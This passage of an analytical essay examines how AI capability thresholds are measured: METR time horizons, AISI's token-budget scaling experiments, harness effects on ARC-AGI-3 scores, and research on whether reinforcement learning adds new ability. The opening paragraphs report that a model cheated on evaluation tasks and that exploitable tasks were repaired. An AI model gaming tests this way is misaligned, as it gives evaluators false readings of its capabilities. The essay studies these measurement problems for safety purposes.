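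The best remedy is to repair the tasks the model cheated on and rerun them. METR did some of this in its January revision, when it changed or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. But repairs take time, and a strong model may find new flaws in the repaired tasks. A developer that needs a decision before a release date could at least publish all three values and treat the result as unresolved if they fall on both sides of the threshold.

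METR in effect did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. It based its verdict on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. METR was probably right, but an argument from the trend is least reliable for a model that breaks sharply from it, and a threshold for recursive self-improvement exists largely to catch such a model.

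### Longer tasks and human judges

METR has since relied less on tasks that a computer can score. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and an exercise in conceptual reasoning. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a broader update on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

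The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

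Tricks that fool test software are less likely to fool human judges, who can also assess research judgement that automatic scoring misses. But human judges can disagree with one another, as staff do in Anthropic's surveys. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The main complaint about the time horizon is now the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks select for tidy tasks and that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures partly support him. Its agents succeeded on 35 per cent of internal tasks of four to eight hours, which implies that their 50 per cent horizon on the company's own work is shorter than that.

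His title goes too far, since METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and has found that models do substantially worse when people assess their output as a whole. A threshold for automated research should account for this gap. METR's tasks may be a better guide to cyberattacks, because an attacker often knows at once whether an exploit has worked.

### t-AGI and the cost of success

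The idea of rating AI by how long tasks take humans is older than METR's measure. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term t-AGI for a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. METR's horizon is much narrower, because it mostly covers software work and requires the model only to pass each task, not outdo experts. But it does give a way to measure something like t, which Greenblatt had doubted was possible even in principle.

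Neither definition limits how much can be spent on running the AI. A commenter on *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* objects that an AI might need "an obscene amount of test-time compute" to succeed at a task, which makes it unclear whether it can do the task. Greenblatt's own measure avoids this problem by capping what a company may spend on AI assistance.

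Suppose an engineer's eight-hour day costs $800, and a model succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks of that length with a budget of $50 per task and on 50 per cent with $5,000. Its time horizon is eight hours at the $5,000 budget and about 1.9 hours at the $50 budget, if its curve of success rate against task length is as shallow as that of Opus 4.5.

The reply in the comments is that the gap between what an AI can do at a reasonable cost and what it can do at an absurd cost may stay small. Most improvements to AI systems would then be larger than this gap, so abilities that were absurdly expensive in one model would be affordable in the next. In the example, the cheap horizon would have to grow a little over fourfold to reach eight hours, which would take about nine months at one doubling every 131 days.

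That is a fair reason not to worry much about cost when forecasting AI over several years. It is weaker for a safety threshold, because many developers now release new models less than nine months apart. A government may also be willing to pay an absurd price for one working cyberattack, and a company may be willing to do the same for an AI that speeds up its next generation of research. The reply also contains no measurement to support its claim that the range is small. Measuring the range would require running the same model at several budgets.

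METR gives each run a token limit and a time limit, then checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, to guard against a low score caused only by a tight budget. METR's description of the method doesn't include the limits or a rule for deciding what is enough. These details hardly matter if a model's success rate levels off as the budget grows, because any budget beyond that point gives about the same horizon. But if the success rate keeps rising, the horizon depends on the limit METR sets.

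## Scores at larger token budgets and in different harnesses

Evaluators can find out how much a score depends on the token budget by running the same models with far more tokens than usual. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did this in June 2026 with twelve models on seven benchmarks, using caps of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Scores on some benchmarks were still rising at the cap, while scores on one had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

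### How AISI varied the budget

The main experiment used three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro involves making changes to real software projects. FrontierMath contains expert-level maths problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, models respond to medical conversations, and a grader scores the responses against criteria written by doctors.

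A model had five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. Within each attempt, it could submit an answer, reason further and submit another, up to 999 times. Under the first condition, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended with the first right answer. Under the second, it was told only that its answer had been saved. An attempt also ended when the tokens ran out, or when another AI judged that the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

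All six models ran in the same simple harness. Whenever an attempt's text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. This technique, called compaction, lets an attempt continue past the amount of text a model can take in at once.

McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests. The first is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a security flaw or breaking a cipher. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, attempted these tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, is a cyber range (a simulated corporate network for practising attacks) in which a model has to steal data from a protected database in 32 steps. Five of the ten models attempted it, with a cap of 100 million tokens.

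### The curve and its slope at the cap

An inference-scaling curve shows what share of attempts have succeeded by the time the model has used a given number of tokens. If attempt i first produces a right answer after κᵢ tokens, and there are N attempts, the height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

$$y(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

where the term being added is 1 if attempt i has succeeded by then and 0 if it hasn't. HealthBench gives partial credit, so its curve uses the best score in each attempt.

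Suppose a model makes five attempts. It succeeds after 0.4 million tokens in one, 2 million in another and 6 million in a third, and fails in the other two. Its score is 20 per cent at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40 per cent at 5 million and 60 per cent at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would have reported only the 20 per cent score.

To judge whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget, McFadyen and colleagues compare its height at the cap with its height at half the cap:

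$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 57 to 60 per cent over the last doubling of the budget, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat any slope under 1 point as a plateau, a cutoff set by convention rather than by a statistical test.

By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at the cap, so their scores at 50 million tokens are lower bounds on what they can do. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have got as far as it could, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing a high share of the steps.

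### What the extra tokens added

For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much the average score rose between evaluators' usual token budget and AISI's cap. Some caps are only slightly above the usual budget and others are hundreds of times larger, so the last column of this table shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
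|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two large gains have margins of error nearly as large as the gains. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain, because 11.7 points on 12 problems is about 1.4 problems.

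The small gain on TerminalBench came from a token cap just over a third larger than the usual budget. Relative to the size of the budget increase, scores rose more than on Humanity's Last Exam, where the increase was much larger, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The usual budget is an estimate, because TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues converted its limits, which range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, into roughly 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and measured the gain from the top of that range.

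The measured gain depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account from July, starts at 1 million tokens and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. Someone who saw only one of these figures could conclude that the budget barely affects software scores, or that it affects them strongly.

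Readers of published scores often can't tell which token budget applied. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards, and found no token limit stated in 42 of them. A threshold of "70 per cent on TerminalBench" would also leave the budget unspecified.

### Long attacks and small budgets

Extra tokens had their clearest effect on AISI's cybersecurity tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, had already recommended large token budgets for such tests. In the July account, models solved about 8 per cent of the capture-the-flag tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

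An evaluator who capped runs on the range at 10 million tokens would have seen every model fail, and could have made the kind of inability argument that Google DeepMind's method allows. That argument would have been wrong, and the additional tokens were not expensive. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 a run for AISI's earlier work on The Last Ones, which used up to 100 million tokens.

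Tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens. For 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared how long each task takes a person and the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields.

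A fixed budget therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, which can lower a model's measured time horizon. AISI estimates that on its capture-the-flag tasks, the best current models have an 80 per cent horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A rule that applied from a horizon of eight hours would cover these models at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. Even without cheating, the budget can change the horizon about as much as discarding cheating attempts changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

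### Harder tasks, fewer tokens or steadier results

McFadyen and colleagues separated three ways a newer model can beat an older one at the same budget. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs on the tasks within its reach. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to estimate the change from the oldest model tested to the newest on tasks of average difficulty.

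| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task, newest relative to oldest | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | 25% | +22 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | 67% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | 51% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | 81% | +10 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That fairly summarizes the table as a whole, but it understates the drop in token use on cybersecurity tasks, where the newest model needed only a quarter as many tokens as the oldest.

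A model that needs fewer tokens per task can solve more tasks within a fixed budget. But newer models can also solve additional tasks that tend to be harder and need longer attempts, which makes a fixed budget more limiting. On the cybersecurity tasks, the gap between scores at small and large budgets has widened even though efficiency improved most there, so evaluators can't assume that an old budget will become more adequate with each generation.

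AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, which the averages do not show. If a threat model depends on one particular skill, the AI model best at that skill could therefore be different from the one with the highest average score.

### Newer models gain more from a larger budget

Once a model starts to solve tasks, its curve can rise gently or steeply. McFadyen and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of models, to test whether newer models had steeper curves. The correlation is +1 if the newer model in every pair has the steeper curve, −1 if the older one always does, and about 0 if age makes no difference.

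The correlation was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.6 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, only 0.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. So the claim that small budgets increasingly understate newer models has good support in cybersecurity and some support in two other areas, but it doesn't hold generally. With six models on each of the main benchmarks, a few different results would change the correlations noticeably.

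In cybersecurity, the token budget affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI earlier estimated that horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens. If the 4.7-month figure held over that year at the small budget, the doubling time at the large one would be 4.7/1.6, or about 2.9 months. A company that used the 4.7-month figure to predict when its models would go from a two-hour horizon to a 16-hour one, which is three doublings, would expect to have 14 months to prepare its safeguards but would have about nine.

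An error that grows with each model generation is more serious for a safety rule than a constant one, because a correction worked out on last year's models will be too small for this year's. If small budgets always halved the measured horizon, a developer could compensate by setting the threshold at half the dangerous level.

### Credit for any right answer

The scoring behind the curves is lenient because an attempt counts as a success once it produces a right answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. A curve therefore can't fall when a model makes its own work worse. McFadyen and colleagues checked the effect by rescoring the attempts made without feedback, counting only the first or last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

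The loss matters most to someone who can't tell which submission is right. A small pilot suggested that another AI could pick out the right one often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. A person who asks an AI an unsolved scientific question has no answer key, so the smaller figure is closer to ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by elimination, but learning that an answer is wrong helps considerably on the remaining questions too.

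The same feedback is fairly realistic for a cyberattack but would be much less realistic for laboratory work, where an experiment can take days or weeks to fail. A protocol can therefore be about right for one threat model and too generous for another.

Other features of the study probably make the scores too low. Every model ran in the same plain harness, and the researchers didn't try cleverer ways of dividing up the work, so a determined attacker might do better. The effects of two other weaknesses are harder to predict. GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, graded Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and the newer models may have been trained on some of FrontierMath's public problems.

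### When a fixed budget is enough

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, another 14 million tokens per attempt added about as little. When a larger budget adds this little, an evaluator with limited money would do better to spend it on more tasks or more repeated attempts, which would narrow the margin of error. Fixed budgets also make results easier to reproduce, and if a product limits how long the model may work, the score at that limit is the relevant one.

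Evaluators can't know that a budget is large enough until they have tried a larger one, and they may need to check again for each new generation of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as budgets grew, while later ones generally kept improving. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", large enough that the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It also hopes to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, which would remove much of the expense if it works.

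Scores that have stopped rising with more tokens can still rise with repeated attempts. On HealthBench, where a success meant scoring above the median, scores rose by 14.2 points between the first submission and the best one. Most of that gain came within three submissions, and three short answers probably fit into the usual budget. Splitting the full budget into ten separate attempts, with credit if any one succeeded (pass@10), raised the success rate from 50 to 78 per cent. On the maths and software benchmarks, splitting added 3 to 6 points, though on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

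### From o3 to ARC-AGI-3

AISI kept the harness the same to isolate the effect of the budget. Results on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, show how scores differ when the harness changes too.

In the first well-known case in the series, only the budget changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing power. That is a gain of roughly 5 points per tenfold increase in computing power. ARC Prize later estimated that the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560; a person would do one for about $5. As a result, ARC Prize began to require cost figures alongside scores. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April, so neither score described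 the model available to the public.

The current benchmark, introduced in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, rules and goal. People can solve all of the games, but every frontier model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

That comparison was partly a product of the scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score on each level is

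$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^2\right),$$

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If the person needs 10 moves and the model finishes the level in 100, the model gets 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so a model may think for as long as it likes between them without losing points. The score says how much experience of the game a model needs, and nothing about how much test-time compute it uses.

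By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent in the official harness. OpenAI thought its model's score was suspiciously low and looked at how the model had played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

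OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves. With the same parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, using about a sixth of the output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's official 30.2, which comes from a separate, non-public set of games, so the two scores aren't comparable.

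OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation makes sense for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The company says that its models can access their earlier reasoning both during training and in its products. Training rewards whatever works under those conditions, so it doesn't teach a model that can always reread its plans to write them out again in its notes. A test that removes the earlier reasoning therefore partly measures how well the model copes with a harness it wasn't trained for.

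Training can also raise a score directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less common way. These results are what one would expect if Anthropic had targeted the benchmark, but they don't prove that it did.

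### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each setting of reasoning effort:

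| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost to the nearest $1,000, Standard | Cost to the nearest $1,000, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
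| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score by 36 points. Changing the effort within that harness moved the score by about 3 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the other harness.

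More computing power doesn't explain the difference, because Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter harness, where it scored higher, on the combinations of game and effort that it solved in both harnesses. Its score in the Standard harness also doesn't rise steadily with effort, since it did worse at low effort than at none. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes scores as typically levelling off as thinking time increases, but Astra's results in the Standard harness are much less orderly.

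This also complicates AISI's curves, because each one shows how scores change with token budget in a single harness. A better harness can raise scores at every budget. A harness that keeps losing what the model has learned may also make the curve flatten early, and evaluators could easily mistake that for the limit of the model's ability.

Most people heard only the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model saturates the benchmark with this score. News reports, including one by TNW, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is the fairer comparison. This is still a large advance, an eightfold improvement in under two months. ARC Prize accepts that Astra clears the bar it set with ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't claim that the model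 has human-level general intelligence.

### The model or the whole system

ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but a threshold on a safety test could have the same problem. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once "the model" scores 80 per cent. Astra would score well below 80 per cent in one harness and well above it in the other. Two teams testing it could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, unless the developer specifies whether the rule applies to the trained parameters or to the whole system of parameters, harness and tools.

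ARC Prize prefers a plain harness because it wants to measure a model's general ability, without the human ingenuity that goes into software built for a particular task. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which a harness had been made by hand, and 0 per cent with the same harness on another game. The high score reflected what the programmers knew about the first game. A plain harness also allows different companies' models to be compared on equal terms.

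After OpenAI's complaint, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet took a somewhat different position. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, but thinks this is acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

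That rule seems sensible for comparing general ability, but it's wrong for many threat models. An attacker who wants to break into one kind of industrial control system has good reason to build a harness full of knowledge about that system. As with the Duke harness, success would be little evidence of the model's general intelligence, but the break-in would still be real. To assess that threat, an evaluator needs the kind of specialised harness that ARC Prize excludes.

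The right answer also depends on what the safeguard is meant to protect. Security against theft protects the model's parameters, which a thief could run in any harness. The thief would have little trouble adding retained reasoning and compaction, since the open-source software that AISI uses for its tests already includes compaction. The relevant score is therefore the best one a capable thief could get. Safeguards on a public product apply to the system customers use, including its length limits, its tools and any software customers can add.

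Developers who test the whole system need to test more often, because its score can change without further training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. If a developer assesses each model only once, before release, a later improvement to the harness could push the system over a threshold without triggering a new assessment. Harding and Sharadin suggest that very elaborate software makes a new model, which would require a new assessment, but two common settings hardly count as elaborate. A full assessment after every software change would be unworkable for products that change every week. A developer could instead repeat a small set of tests after each substantial change and run the full assessment only if the results change.

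Models are also becoming harder to separate from the systems around them, because they now write some of the software in those systems. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find paths, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But no programmer had put knowledge of the game into those tools, so the usual reason for excluding custom-harness results from a model's score doesn't apply to them.

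## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Token budgets and harnesses can change a model's score without changing its parameters. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about what this achieves. It may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model reliable on problems that the base model, the model before this training, already solved occasionally. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

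### Two curves that cross

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a base model solves every task in a benchmark on 2 per cent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves 80 per cent of the tasks with probability 0.6 and never solves the others. The two curves are

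$$\text{base: } 1-0.98^k,\qquad \text{trained: } 0.8\,(1-0.4^k).$$

| Attempts per task | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 98% | 80% |

Which model has the greater capability depends on whether someone can check the attempts. With a free and perfect check, the base model is better from 80 attempts onwards, where the curves cross. Without a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the trained model is the better choice, because it is right nearly half the time. Asking the base model 200 times and taking the most common answer would help only if its wrong answers were scattered enough for the right one to come up most often.

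Checks are rarely perfect. If a check accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, only about 29 per cent of the base model's accepted answers are right, compared with 95 per cent of the trained model's. Which model is more useful to an attacker also depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. An attacker willing to break into any of a hundred companies should prefer the trained model even with a perfect check, because so many of its attempts work. But if the attacker has to get into one particular company, the base model may be the only one that ever succeeds.

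### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found crossings like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The paper compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, with versions trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers. The largest tests used 1,024 attempts per problem.

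Estimating pass@k from only k attempts gives noisy results, so they made a larger number of attempts, n, counted the right ones, c, and calculated what share of all possible groups of k contains at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent.

In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition-level maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

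| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement at one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a reinforcement-learned version solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

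Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model sample good solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k. Their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is less well supported than the counts, because it rests partly on a perplexity comparison that covers only two problems.

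### Longer and broader training

The best-known reply is ProRL (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA who suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one field, such as maths. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on maths, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles, and argued that reinforcement learning on this scale does extend what a model can solve.

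ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 training steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) got the same model improving again by raising the number of attempts per problem in each training round from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem on 0.5 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success to learn from is about 8 per cent with 16 attempts and 92 per cent with 512. Some apparent limits of reinforcement learning may therefore come from training with too few attempts per problem.

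*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with BroRL, tested ProRL's models against their base model on some 3,400 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at most of them. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Luck affects both counts, because a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average still has a 37 per cent chance of failing in all 8,192. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

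The details partly support ProRL's case. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside maths, and on a few kinds of puzzle the trained model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. More often, training made rare successes common. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model was right on 96 per cent of single attempts and the base model on 12 per cent, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

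### Lucky guesses and unsound reasoning

Large values of k also reward guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that base models' gains at large k on such problems can be misleading for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if the reasoning was also sound. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

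That result depends on using an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning, although Wen and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the base model might be guessing. They read its solutions to the 25 hardest school-level maths problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also saw the same crossings in programming, where guesswork almost never passes a full set of tests.

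Whether a model's reasoning is sound often doesn't matter for a safety threshold, because a working exploit does the same damage either way. Guessing is a more serious problem for tests that stand in for a dangerous task, because a lucky multiple-choice answer about a virus doesn't help anyone make the virus.

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of attempts are correct. In the earlier example, the base model scores 100 per cent at a τ of 1 per cent and zero at a τ of 50 per cent, while the trained model scores 80 per cent at both. Anyone who uses the measure has to state how often a model must solve a problem to count as capable of solving it, though this doesn't settle the disagreement about capability.

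### Which crossings hold up

Published curves can cross by chance. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) counted a crossing as real only if there was statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model met the requirement, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing multiple models.

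Token limits explain some of the confusion. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of tokens on 31 per cent of its attempts and its trained version on 12 per cent. The two models' curves didn't cross at that limit but clearly crossed at 32,000 tokens on the same problems, so the lower limit had understated what the base model could do.

Yang then tested four models at the larger limit on 1,060 fresh competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them ProRL's, fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. The results did not support a loss for the two models with 7 billion parameters in up to 128 attempts. In separate training runs from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four reinforcement-learned versions fell behind the base at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained on worked solutions stayed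 ahead of the base throughout.

Yang also traced the losses to 2 to 3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve. On these, the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. The usual explanation is that training weakens a model on hard problems generally, but Yang found that the trained model did better on hard problems on average. The base model solved two of the AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL's model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. For most problems lost in this way, the trained model still failed when Yang started it with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning.

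*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect losses. In its mathematical model, once a system has specialised strategies for different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. Such losses are compatible with Yang's 7-billion-parameter results, since a loss on one problem need not make the overall curve cross.

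Changes to the training method can reduce or reverse the losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved once in eight training attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100 per cent. More training on it can't raise that figure, but can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, extending training from five passes through the data to twenty raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

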